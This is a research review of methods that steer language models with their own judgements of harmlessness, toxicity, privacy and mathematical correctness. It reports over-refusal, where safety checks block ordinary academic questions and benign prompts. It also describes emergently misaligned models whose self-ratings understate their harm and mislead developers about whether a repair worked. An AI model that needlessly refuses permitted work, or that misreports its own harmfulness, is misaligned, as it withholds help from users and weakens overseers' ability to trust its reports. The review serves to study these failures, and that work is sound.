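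## Steering experiments on harmlessness and toxicity

Harmlessness is harder to judge than gloominess because a harmful reply may be polite, whereas a judge can often recognise a gloomy reply by its vocabulary. The RAIN experiments are especially useful because Li and colleagues measured both how accurate the models' verdicts were and how much the search improved their replies.

### RAIN's gains and the accuracy of its judges

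The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and included many sensitive questions. When one asked for a music producer's home address, ordinary generation gave an address, while RAIN gave none and suggested the producer's official website. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were harmless and whether the models' own judgements were correct.

| Model | Accuracy of its verdicts | Harmless replies, ordinary generation | Harmless replies, best of 500 | Harmless replies, RAIN |
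|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 91.1% | – | 98.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |

The largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, judged with 98% accuracy. RAIN did no better than ordinary generation on two GPT-neo models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. It made small models' replies slightly less helpful, but not those of large models.

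RAIN multiplied the odds of a harmless reply by 1.25 for LLaMA 7B, 1.5 for LLaMA-2 7B, 5.6 for LLaMA-2 13B and 7 for LLaMA 30B. The models that judged more accurately gained more, but LLaMA-2 13B, with 61% accuracy, gained almost as much as LLaMA 30B, with 81%. A judge with low accuracy can still help this much because most replies were already harmless. For example, a judge that accepted 58% of LLaMA-2 13B's harmless replies and 10% of its harmful ones would be right only 61% of the time, because it would reject so many harmless replies. Keeping only the replies it accepted would still raise the harmless share from 91.1% to 98.3%. Li and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the judges were strict or lenient.

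### How search could help with a judge near chance

Choosing among 500 replies did not make LLaMA 7B's replies more harmless. The judge, which was 52% accurate, may have been unable to pick out the harmless ones. If it is right 52% of the time about harmless and harmful replies alike, choosing a reply it accepts raises the harmless share only from 64% to 66%, however many samples there are. This explanation is more likely than Li and colleagues' suggestion that there are too many possible replies for random sampling to search well. Almost two-thirds of LLaMA 7B's ordinary replies were harmless, so for most prompts the 500 samples must have included plenty of harmless ones.

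RAIN's search raised it to 69% with the same judge. One possible reason is that the search averages many verdicts. Suppose one opening leads only to harmless replies and another only to harmful ones. With a single verdict on each, a judge that is right 52% of the time prefers the better opening 52% of the time. With 25 independent verdicts on each, the better opening has the higher average about 61% of the time, and with 100 verdicts about 71%. Choosing among 500 complete replies uses just as many verdicts but spreads them over 500 different texts, so the errors don't average out for any one text. Averaging helps only if the judge's errors vary from one verdict to the next.

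Unfinished replies may also be easier to judge. A few words such as "I'm sorry, but" can show how a reply will continue, and the search can act on them before the text becomes long and mixed. The reported accuracies don't measure how well the models judged such beginnings.

Swapping the answer labels could also help, because verdicts that follow the label instead of the text cancel out. If LLaMA 7B chose by label for 90% of texts and was right about 70% of the rest, its overall accuracy would be 52%, even though its verdicts on the rest were quite informative. But those verdicts should then have helped it choose among 500 replies, unless that test didn't swap the labels.

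Part of the gain may come from RAIN's search method rather than from the judge. RAIN chooses branches partly by the model's original probabilities, so it favours probable text more than ordinary sampling does, and probable replies may be safer. Running RAIN with random verdicts would measure this effect, but Li and colleagues don't report such a test.

The gain for LLaMA 7B could also be due to chance. All the percentages in the comparison with 500 samples are consistent with a test of 202 prompts. If the test was that size, LLaMA 7B gave only ten more harmless replies with RAIN than without it, which is about one standard error if the two sets of replies are treated as independent. The gain for LLaMA 30B would be 30 replies, which is far too many to be due to chance.

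### GPT-4 as the standard for both measurements

GPT-4 checked both the judge's verdicts and the final replies, so any kind of harm it misses affects both measurements. If the judge misses the same kind of harm, its acceptance counts as correct and the resulting reply counts as harmless. Some of the correlation between judge accuracy and the size of the gains could come from larger models' judgements being closer to GPT-4's.

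Ten people who hadn't written the paper therefore rated LLaMA-2 13B's replies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 89.5% harmless with ordinary generation and 96.6% with RAIN, a gain of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 7.2 in GPT-4's ratings. This is good evidence that people would also see an improvement for this model. But the human ratings don't test GPT-4's assessment of the verdicts, and similar overall results don't show that GPT-4 and the human raters objected to the same replies.

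### SelfControl on toxic text

Cai and colleagues tested a narrower guideline. Three models continued text from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings used to test whether models generate toxic text. The researchers used SelfControl to ask each model "Was the last response toxic?" and push the answer towards "No". The table gives the average toxicity score from Perspective, followed by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Lower toxicity scores are better, and low perplexity usually means fluent text.

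| Method | Toxicity, Llama-2 7B | Toxicity, Mistral 7B | Toxicity, Llama-3.1 8B | Perplexity, Llama-2 7B | Perplexity, Mistral 7B | Perplexity, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.440 | 0.427 | 0.394 | 1.90 | 2.23 | 3.25 |
| System prompt | 0.415 | 0.452 | 0.497 | 1.92 | 1.87 | 3.38 |
| Reading Vector | 0.460 | 0.333 | 0.342 | 1.94 | 3.44 | 3.14 |
| Contrast Vector | 0.410 | 0.401 | 0.310 | 1.68 | 2.27 | 2.34 |
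| Model Arithmetic | 0.336 | 0.267 | 0.244 | 3.77 | 10.53 | 19.10 |
| SelfControl | 0.285 | 0.282 | 0.312 | 1.96 | 3.07 | 2.87 |
| SelfControl, prefix version | 0.314 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 2.12 | 2.51 | 2.46 |

SelfControl reduced toxicity by about a third on Llama-2 and Mistral and by a fifth on Llama-3.1. On Llama-3.1, the Contrast Vector reduced toxicity equally well and produced more predictable text. Model Arithmetic changes the token probabilities directly and here used a separate toxicity classifier. It had the lowest toxicity on Llama-3.1, but its perplexity was almost six times that of the uncontrolled model. SelfControl reduced fluency slightly on Llama-2 and more on Mistral.

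An instruction to be polite in the system prompt made two of the three models more toxic, although system prompts had worked better than SelfControl on every emotion. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models follow instructions poorly when they are continuing a text instead of answering a user. SelfControl may have an advantage on such tasks because it doesn't depend on the generator following an instruction.

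Perplexity doesn't measure whether the new text still fits the beginning. SelfControl's calmer replies in the emotion experiments often changed the subject, and a fluent change of subject would count as a success here too. The results also don't show that the gradient found a less toxic direction, since random vectors reduced toxicity about as much.

### Email addresses and ordinary dialogue

SelfControl's most striking result concerns privacy. The prompts gave the model five examples of people's email addresses and then asked for another person's. Without control, the model gave the correct address 58 times and the correct domain, the part after the @ sign, 99 times. These counts were 57 and 98 with a system prompt, 28 and 83 with the Contrast Vector, and both zero with either version of SelfControl.

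However, the test counts only correct addresses and domains, so an invented address at the wrong domain, an irrelevant sentence and a polite refusal would all pass. Even the correct domain disappeared from the model's answers, which suggests that the push stopped the model from continuing the pattern in the examples. That is easier than teaching it which facts are private. Cai and colleagues don't report fluency for this test, or whether the model could still give out a company's public contact address. A developer who only wanted to block email addresses could also use a short text filter.

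On general dialogue, SelfControl had almost no measurable effect. GPT-4 compared Llama-2-7b-chat's replies with and without SelfControl on 250 prompts about harmlessness and 250 about helpfulness. The SelfControl replies won 53.6% of the harmlessness comparisons and 50.8% of the helpfulness comparisons. If SelfControl made no difference, the expected win rate would be 50%. The standard error with 250 comparisons is about 3 percentage points, so neither result is clear evidence of a gain.

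In one example, SelfControl improved a reply by adding a warning but made its opening worse. A user asked how much water to put in a car's gas tank. The ordinary reply declined to give an exact amount and recommended using the correct fuel. SelfControl's reply first said that the amount depends on the engine, the car's age and the climate, and only then warned that water could seriously damage the engine.

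Several differences between the tasks help explain why the narrow targets moved so much further:

- Whether a reply contains an email address is visible in the text, and almost any other reply will do. Judging harmlessness and helpfulness means weighing several qualities, and a change that improves one can damage another.
- Llama-2-7b-chat's training had already made most of its dialogue fairly safe, whereas the privacy prompts had been written to produce leaks. There was more room for improvement.
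- The measurements aren't equivalent. A count can fall from 58 to zero, but a win rate stays close to 50% if most of the new replies are about as good as the old ones.

The judge's signal still had some use for dialogue. When Cai and colleagues trained the model on pairs of better and worse replies produced with SelfControl, the trained model won 56.8% of the harmlessness comparisons and 60.4% of the helpfulness ones. Training combines the signal from many prompts, so errors on individual replies may partly cancel out.

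### Recognising harm and avoiding it

Steering by self-assessment can help most when a model recognises a harmful request but answers it anyway. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 500 harmful requests disguised as innocent tasks, asked five models whether each request was harmful, and separately had the models answer it. They used a GPT model to check whether the answers were safe.

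They published counts for each combination of verdict and answer, so we can check whether judgement and behaviour fail on the same requests. The last two columns below come from those counts.

| Model | Requests recognised as harmful | Safe answers | Recognised, among requests answered safely | Recognised, among requests answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 53% | 76% | 56% |
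| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 35% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 8% | 71% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 37% | 97% | 99.7% |

The two Llama models were more likely to miss a harmful request if they also answered it harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B failed to recognise as harmful 24% of the requests that it answered safely and 44% of those that it answered harmfully, so its judgement was less reliable on the requests where steering was most needed. The other three models did not show this pattern. Even for Llama 3.1 8B, refusing every request that it recognised as harmful would have reduced the share of harmful answers from 47% to 21%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share would have fallen from 92% to 14%.

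All 500 requests were harmful, so a model that called everything harmful would also have scored 100%. The table therefore shows how many harmful requests a judge could catch, but not how many harmless ones it would block. The verdicts are about requests, whereas in SelfControl and RAIN the model judges replies. A suspicious request can get a harmless reply, such as one that explains why the plan is dangerous.

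Ding and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by deleting words from the input and seeing which deletions changed the output most. When Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 judged a prompt, the 15 most influential words covered 33% of the harmful request hidden in it, compared with 16% when they answered the prompt. When answering, the models were influenced more by the surrounding task, such as instructions to create or summarise something. Asking the models for a judgement also shifted their hidden states for disguised requests back towards those for openly harmful ones.

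Their remedy, SAGE, needs no training. It puts two instructions before each request. The first tells the model to check the content and the structure of the task for harm, and the second tells it to refuse if it finds any and to help otherwise. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of replies to seven kinds of disguised request from 1 to 5. The average fell from 4.01 to 1.28 for Gemma 2 9B, from 3.68 to 1.08 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.20 to 1.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. (The paper's headline success rate of 99% is less reliable, because it counts stock phrases such as "I cannot", and SAGE tells the model to begin its refusals with those words.)

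Removing either the instruction to check for harm or the one linking that check to a refusal made Gemma 2 do worse on two kinds of disguised request. Its score rose from 1.00 with both instructions to 3.58 without the first and 2.05 without the second. A model told to check for harm won't necessarily use the result in its answer.

*Self-Guard* (2026) describes the same gap in models that reason at length before answering. A safety reminder made them detect nearly all the risks, but they still often failed to refuse. Strengthening the reminder's effect on their hidden states narrowed the gap. *SDGO* (2025) closes it with further training, using the model's ability to recognise harm as the training signal. It also reports that Qwen2.5 72B recognised 100% of harmful requests but resisted only 21%. The study by Ding and colleagues gives the same figures, so they may not be independent evidence.

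Methods described as "self-alignment" sometimes use a different model as the judge. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo by default both to score replies and to improve the prompts. They left out the safety scores because every method scored highly, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether self-assessment makes replies safer.

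### False alarms and lost helpfulness

The simplest way to act on a harmfulness verdict is to replace any reply judged harmful with a refusal. Ding and colleagues tested such a method, Self-Examination, alongside SAGE. Self-Examination reduced Qwen2.5 7B's average harmfulness from 3.68 to 2.10, but it also blocked answers to ordinary questions. On the academic questions in MMLU, accuracy fell from 72% to 66% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 77% to 61% for GPT-4o-mini. If the blocked answers were as likely to be right as the others, Self-Examination blocked about one in five of GPT-4o-mini's answers.

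Accuracy on school mathematics didn't change for Qwen2.5 7B and fell by only 2 points for GPT-4o-mini. The false alarms therefore seem to depend on the subject, perhaps because academic questions about medicine or law contain more alarming words. A developer who tested a safety judge only on mathematics would miss most of the false alarms.

SAGE had smaller side effects. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU fell by 1 point, and GPT-4o-mini's rose by 3. GPT-4o's ratings of the general quality of Qwen2.5 7B's replies fell from 4.58 to 4.39 out of 5, and its ratings of their depth fell more. Gemma 2 9B's rating for engaging replies fell from 4.79 to 3.90.

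*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective method, which keeps the model's first reply unless there is strong evidence against it. The method combines fixed rules with a probe of the model's hidden states after it has processed the request. If the request looks harmful and the model has answered it, the method substitutes a standard refusal. If the request looks harmless and the model has refused, the method prompts it for a new reply. The model's weights don't change, but the probe is trained on 1,188 labelled prompts, so the method doesn't rely purely on the model's own judgement.

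The probe separated harmful from innocent requests very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Across three small models and three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose by 12 to 44 percentage points. The largest rise was for Llama-3.2-3B on Do-Not-Answer, from 50% to 94%. But before steering, the model had given unsafe help on only 3% of those requests. Most of the answers it gave instead of refusing were evidently safe already, so the extra refusals prevented very little harm. The gain was much more meaningful on HarmBench, where the same model's unsafe answers fell from 29% to 2%.

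Chang and colleagues measured needless refusals on two sets of innocent requests that sound dangerous:

| Model | OR-Bench, before | OR-Bench, with RISA | XSTest, before | XSTest, with RISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26% | 24% | 12% | 15% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 46% | 7% | 13% |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, the improvement for Qwen3-4B on OR-Bench and the deterioration for Llama-3.2-3B on XSTest. The results are lopsided partly because imposing a refusal is easier than undoing one. A program can always impose a refusal by printing it, but to undo one it has to get a useful answer from the same model, which may refuse again.

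### When the model itself has learned to misbehave

A model's self-assessment would be especially valuable if it gave warning of bad behaviour. Researchers can test this using emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad output makes it harmful on unrelated subjects too.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They then asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful, without showing them any of their replies. They measured actual harmfulness from the worst of ten replies to each prompt. On scales from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.71 for actual harmfulness and 0.62 for self-rated harmfulness. Both figures were close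 to zero before this training. Across 15 versions of the models, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.79.

After the researchers tried to repair the models by training them on correct answers, the self-ratings no longer agreed with the models' actual harmfulness. The trivia models' average self-rating fell to 0.14, but their actual harmfulness fell only to 0.43. Most of the remaining harm came from the two smaller models, which must have averaged about 0.55, compared with 0.67 before the repair. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have greatly overestimated the repair's success.

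Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the training data can determine whether a harmful model describes itself as harmful. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and had each model choose between descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system.

| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful reply in at least one of ten tries |
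|---|---|---|
| Financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three models never identified with the misaligned system. When the model trained on insecure code saw one of its own replies beside an alternative, it picked out its own 97% of the time if the reply was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was very harmful. On a graded self-assessment, however, these models did not describe themselves as perfectly safe. They scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, a change that did not show up when they chose between two descriptions.

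For steering, how such a model judges a particular reply matters more. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the models their own replies, all of them rated harmful replies as less harmful than they were and harmless replies as more harmful. Models that called themselves misaligned were no more accurate than the others, and the same error appeared when they rated other models' replies. The error may be partly statistical, since noisy ratings tend to fall closer to the middle of the scale than the true values.

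Ratings pulled towards the middle of the scale can still be in the right order. Choosing the least harmful of several replies might therefore work, but a fixed threshold could let harmful text through. Fine-tuning changes how the model judges text as well as how it writes it, so a developer would have to recheck the threshold against outside ratings after each round of training, or keep a copy of the original model as the judge.

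## Steering experiments on reasoning and truthfulness

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem may read like a right one, so shared errors are a greater risk here than with tone or toxicity. The results are easier to measure, though, because researchers know the right answers.

### SelfControl on school mathematics and city statements

Cai and colleagues tested SelfControl with Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

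| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No control | 26.6% |
| SelfControl, prefix version | 27.1% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 35.0% |
| SelfControl | 37.3% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding | 42.0% |

These percentages are consistent with testing on the full set of 1,319 problems. If so, SelfControl solved 141 more problems than the uncontrolled model, which is far too many to be due to chance. But it solved only 31 more than the step-by-step prompt, a difference of about 1.3 standard errors, and the prompt needs no search. The prefix version solved seven more than the uncontrolled model, too few to show a clear gain.

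Chain-of-thought decoding, which doesn't ask the model for a verdict, did best on this task, ahead of steering by an appended question. It starts several replies with different first tokens and favours one whose final answer is clearly more probable than the alternatives. Cai and colleagues don't report which question they appended.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Without SelfControl, the model multiplied the three and the four by seven, as if for a week, and concluded that Janet earns −$2 a day. With SelfControl, it correctly answered $18. The paper prints ten examples, and SelfControl corrects the answer in all of them, so they don't show how often it makes a correct answer wrong. Some of the errors might have been fixed by any new attempt. In a problem about downloads, for example, the first solution was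 correct until the last line, where the model added 60, 180 and 126 and got 466 instead of 366. Cai and colleagues tested random vectors only on toxicity, so it isn't clear whether the gradient or the repeated attempts produced the gain in mathematics.

Their truthfulness test isolates the gradient's effect better. LLaMA-2-13B-chat classified statements of the form "[city] is in [country]" as true or false after two worked examples. The program applied only the first gradient and didn't search for a better reply, so selection among replies can't explain the result.

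| Method | Plain statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 91.7% | 55.8% |
| Contrast Vector | 95.5% | 50.4% |
| SelfControl | 97.7% | 55.9% |

SelfControl removed almost three-quarters of the errors on plain statements. This is some of the best evidence that the direction of its push can matter, but a comparison with random vectors would make it stronger. SelfControl made no difference on statements with "is not in", where the model was only a little better than guessing. A model that misreads "not" when it answers will probably also misread it when it judges the answer. The 3.1% gain in truthfulness in the paper's abstract is an average over both kinds of statement, and nearly all of it comes from the plain ones.

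### RAIN on common misconceptions

Li and colleagues tested RAIN with LLaMA-2-chat 13B on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions. Two GPT-3 models were fine-tuned to rate whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. With RAIN, the share of answers that were both rose from 68.5% to 72.8%. The share that were informative barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.6%, so the model didn't become more truthful by declining to answer.

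On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, the gain would be about 35 answers, or slightly less than two standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of RAIN's verdicts only for harmfulness, so it is unclear how well the model could judge truth. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested gained almost nothing on average from choosing among their own answers to TruthfulQA questions.

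RAIN may have done better because its search averages many verdicts. Misconceptions may also be easier for a model to catch in its own answers than errors about obscure facts. Training text often contains both the popular error and its correction, so a model may write the error and still recognise it as wrong.

### Early gains from judging each step

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether a model could improve its own reasoning at all. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, reported clear gains from judging a solution one step at a time. The generator proposes several possible next steps. The judge, which is the same model, reads the problem and the solution so far and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the latest step is correct. Each step then gets the score

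score = P^λ × C^(1−λ)

where P is the probability the generator gives to the step, C is the probability the judge gives to "correct", and λ is 0.5. A likely step that the judge distrusts, with P = 0.9 and C = 0.1, scores 0.3. A less likely step that it trusts, with P = 0.4 and C = 0.9, scores 0.6. The program multiplies the scores along each solution and tends to keep the partial solutions with the highest totals.

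With Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote its solutions as short Python programs, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 80.2%. Accuracy was 74.5% with P alone and 77.1% with C alone, so the two signals complemented each other. But the search used 27,700 tokens per problem, compared with 300 for an ordinary solution. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several ordinary solutions, reached 80.4% with 7,400 tokens. Combining the search with voting reached 85.5% but used 550,000 tokens.

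Xie and colleagues therefore compared the methods using roughly equal compute, with Llama-2 13B. The search beat majority voting on all five sets of arithmetic problems, by 0.8 to 5.9 percentage points, and lost by 0.4 points on both sets of common-sense questions. The results differed because the judge's confidence was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones in arithmetic, but almost the same for both in common-sense reasoning. For example, when asked whether Freya is a combination of Athena and Aphrodite, the model reasoned that the answer must be no because Freya is Norse and the other two are Greek. The judge gave this argument a high score, but the expected answer was yes, since Freya is a goddess of both war and love.

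Besides the model itself, the method used example evaluations that Xie and colleagues wrote by hand for the judge's prompt, and Python to do the calculations in the arithmetic tests.

### When the program knows the right answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged a different set of results, in which a model revised its finished answers. They found that earlier studies, including the one that introduced the Reflexion method, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. They repeated the procedure with and without this use of the correct answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

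| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, stopping once correct | Revised without the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

A program that stops revising once the answer is correct changes only wrong answers, so revision can't lower accuracy. Even random guessing raises accuracy under this rule. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so up to two random guesses among the four untried options would correct half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on average, raising its accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% (75.8 + 24.2 × 2/4). GPT-3.5's own revisions raised it to 89.7%, so nearly all of the apparent self-correction on these questions could have come from guessing again.

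Without the right answer, the result depends on two rates. Suppose the first answer is right with probability a, and revision spoils a share s of right answers and repairs a share r of wrong ones. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − a) × r > a × s

For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, r would have to be more than 3.1 times s, and for GPT-4, which started at 95.5% accuracy, more than 21 times s. So the more accurate the first answers are, the more reliably the judge has to leave correct ones unchanged. GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its GSM8K answers, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

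The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. Llama-2 70B started at 62.0% on GSM8K. After one round of review, it fell to 43.5% with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify whether the answer was correct and explain why. None of the prompts that Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy above the starting level.

They identified two other sources of inflated gains. One was comparing methods that used unequal amounts of computation. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses, debate gave GPT-3.5 an accuracy of 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses gave 88.2%.

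The other was a weak first prompt. Self-Refine had reported a rise from 44% to 67% on the task of including about 30 given concepts in a text, but its first prompt left out requirements that appeared in the later request for feedback. When Huang and colleagues put clear instructions in the first prompt, the first text scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

The two 2023 papers tested different uses of a model's judgement, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. Xie and colleagues had the judge choose among several candidates for each step, and a noisy judge does limited harm in that role if most of the candidates are good. Huang and colleagues had the model replace a finished answer with a new one, without checking that the new one was better. Their results are strong evidence against asking a model to "check your answer" and accepting whatever it returns,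 but much weaker evidence about using a model's scores to choose among candidates.

### LatentSeek with its own score and with a perfect one

LatentSeek, by Li and colleagues, also reports results with and without the right answers, but labels the first kind clearly as an ideal case. These are averages over five models and two answer formats:

| Problems | Ordinary solution | LatentSeek, own score | LatentSeek, perfect score |
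|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| MATH-500 | 53.3% | 57.8% | 75.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 13.0% |

On GSM8K, steering by the model's own score achieved 56% of the gain from steering by a perfect score, but only 20% on the harder problems in MATH-500. AIME, a competition for US secondary school students, has only 30 problems, so the last row is based on 7, 26 and 39 correct answers out of 300.

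Some of the gain from steering by the model's own score has little to do with reasoning. Without steering, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 68% of GSM8K when it had to put its answer in a box, but only 15% when it had to use JSON, a structured data format. The problems were the same, so most of the JSON failures must have come from the format. LatentSeek raised the JSON figure to 44%, still well below the 68% for boxed answers. For some models and tasks, Li and colleagues also added a reward for correct formatting, an external check. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, handled both formats well and gained less than one point on GSM8K in either, and about three points on MATH-500.

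More rounds helped much more with a perfectly accurate score than with the model's own. With the model's own score, accuracy on GSM8K rose quickly and then levelled off for a while. With a perfectly accurate score and up to 256 rounds, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 82.8% of MATH-500, compared with 74.6% for GPT-4o with a single solution. This shows that the small model's attempts usually included a right answer, and that the hard part was recognising it. It doesn't show that the small model is better at maths than GPT-4o, which had only one attempt at each problem.

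### Selecting by the model's confidence

A program can also choose among a model's attempts without prompting the model to judge them. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the model's confidence at each token by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of the k most probable next tokens and reversing the sign. The result is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the logarithms of the other probabilities are then large and negative. For example, with k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.8.

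The program generates 512 solutions to a problem and scores each one by the model's average confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. It then takes a vote among the highest-scoring 10%, giving more weight to solutions with higher scores. HMMT, like AIME, is a mathematics competition.

| Model | Problems | One solution | Majority of 512 | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
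| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |

Majority voting helped in every case, but filtering by confidence had mixed effects. The rise from 97.0% to 99.9% and the fall from 92.9% to 88.9% each amount to about one problem out of 30. Fu and colleagues averaged 64 runs, but all the runs used the same problems, so the averages are weak evidence of how the method would do on new ones. The gain of about four problems for DeepSeek-8B is more convincing.

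Fu and colleagues warn that relying on a few very confident solutions can lead to a wrong answer if the model is biased. Keeping 90% of the solutions avoids this but usually gives almost the same result as an ordinary vote. Confidence was more dependable for saving computation. Abandoning solutions whose confidence dropped too low cut token use by up to 84.7% compared with full voting, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose.

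Self-verification at scale uses the same large number of attempts but has the model check each one. Suppose that 30 of 100 solutions give the right answer, 50 give the same wrong answer and the other 20 give various other wrong answers. A majority vote picks the wrong answer. If the model accepts 80% of the right solutions and 40% of those with the common wrong answer, the right answer wins by 24 accepted solutions to 20. If it accepts 60% of those wrong solutions, the right answer loses by 24 to 30. More attempts make these proportions more stable but don't change which answer wins. The model is also especially likely to accept a mistake that half of its attempts share.

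### Whether reflection changes wrong answers

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer and often check their work along the way, without a program prompting them to. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how much this checking achieves in *First Try Matters*. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked every place where a solution reached a possible answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. Kang and colleagues counted all the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

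More than 90% of the reflections ended in the same answer as before or in another correct one. In most cases, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to correct.

This is still an improvement on the models of 2023, whose accuracy fell when they revised their answers. The reasoning models have apparently learned not to change correct answers. Small gains can also matter for a strong model. If 20% of its first answers are wrong, a gain of 3 percentage points removes about one error in seven.

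The figures leave out any correction that a model makes before it first reaches an answer, because a model that fixes a mistake partway through gets the first answer right. Kang and colleagues' results are therefore stronger evidence against rechecking a finished answer than against checking during the work, which is closer to what Xie and colleagues tested.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports even weaker results for checks made after the answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting rather than the reasoning. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and turned three right answers into wrong ones. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning, and when a model started again, it often hadn't identified why the previous attempt failed. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures beyond mathematics, on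 an open-ended task.

Models can locate some errors when they know that one exists. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers inserted a single error into chains of arithmetic and solutions to equations, then asked Qwen-3-4B-Instruct for the earliest wrong step. The model picked exactly the right step in a fair share of cases, and when it missed, it only occasionally chose a much later one. But this was easier than checking ordinary work, because the model could infer from the request that there was an error, and it didn't have to find one of its own, which models often miss.

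### What training adds

Many reasoning models acquired their habits through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's final answers with known ones and rewards the correct ones. Others learned by imitating solutions from models trained this way. Their ability to check their work comes partly from this external check during training, so it isn't evidence that untrained self-assessment would have been enough.

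Kang and colleagues tested what models learn from text full of reflection. They took correct solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets, cutting the solutions off at the first appearance of an answer in one set, the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each set, using 28 million tokens each time. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 percentage points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and better reflection for only 0.3.

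They conclude that reflective text mainly teaches a model to solve problems on the first try, perhaps because it shows several routes to the same answer. But the experiment was unlikely to teach a model to correct its mistakes. All the shortened solutions were correct, even those that ended at the first answer, so the training text must have contained few examples of a wrong first answer being corrected. Training on such corrections might give a different result.

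A model without reasoning training may gain from a program that samples several solutions and scores them. A reasoning model already does some of this within a single reply, so another request to check the answer will probably add little. A developer could instead stop the reflection early. When Kang and colleagues did this after a few plausible answers, the models used 24.5% fewer tokens but lost up to 2.9% in accuracy, which is about as large as the gain from reflection itself.

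### Computer-checked proofs

Much of the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 comes with computer-checked proofs. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules, which makes it an unusually reliable external check.

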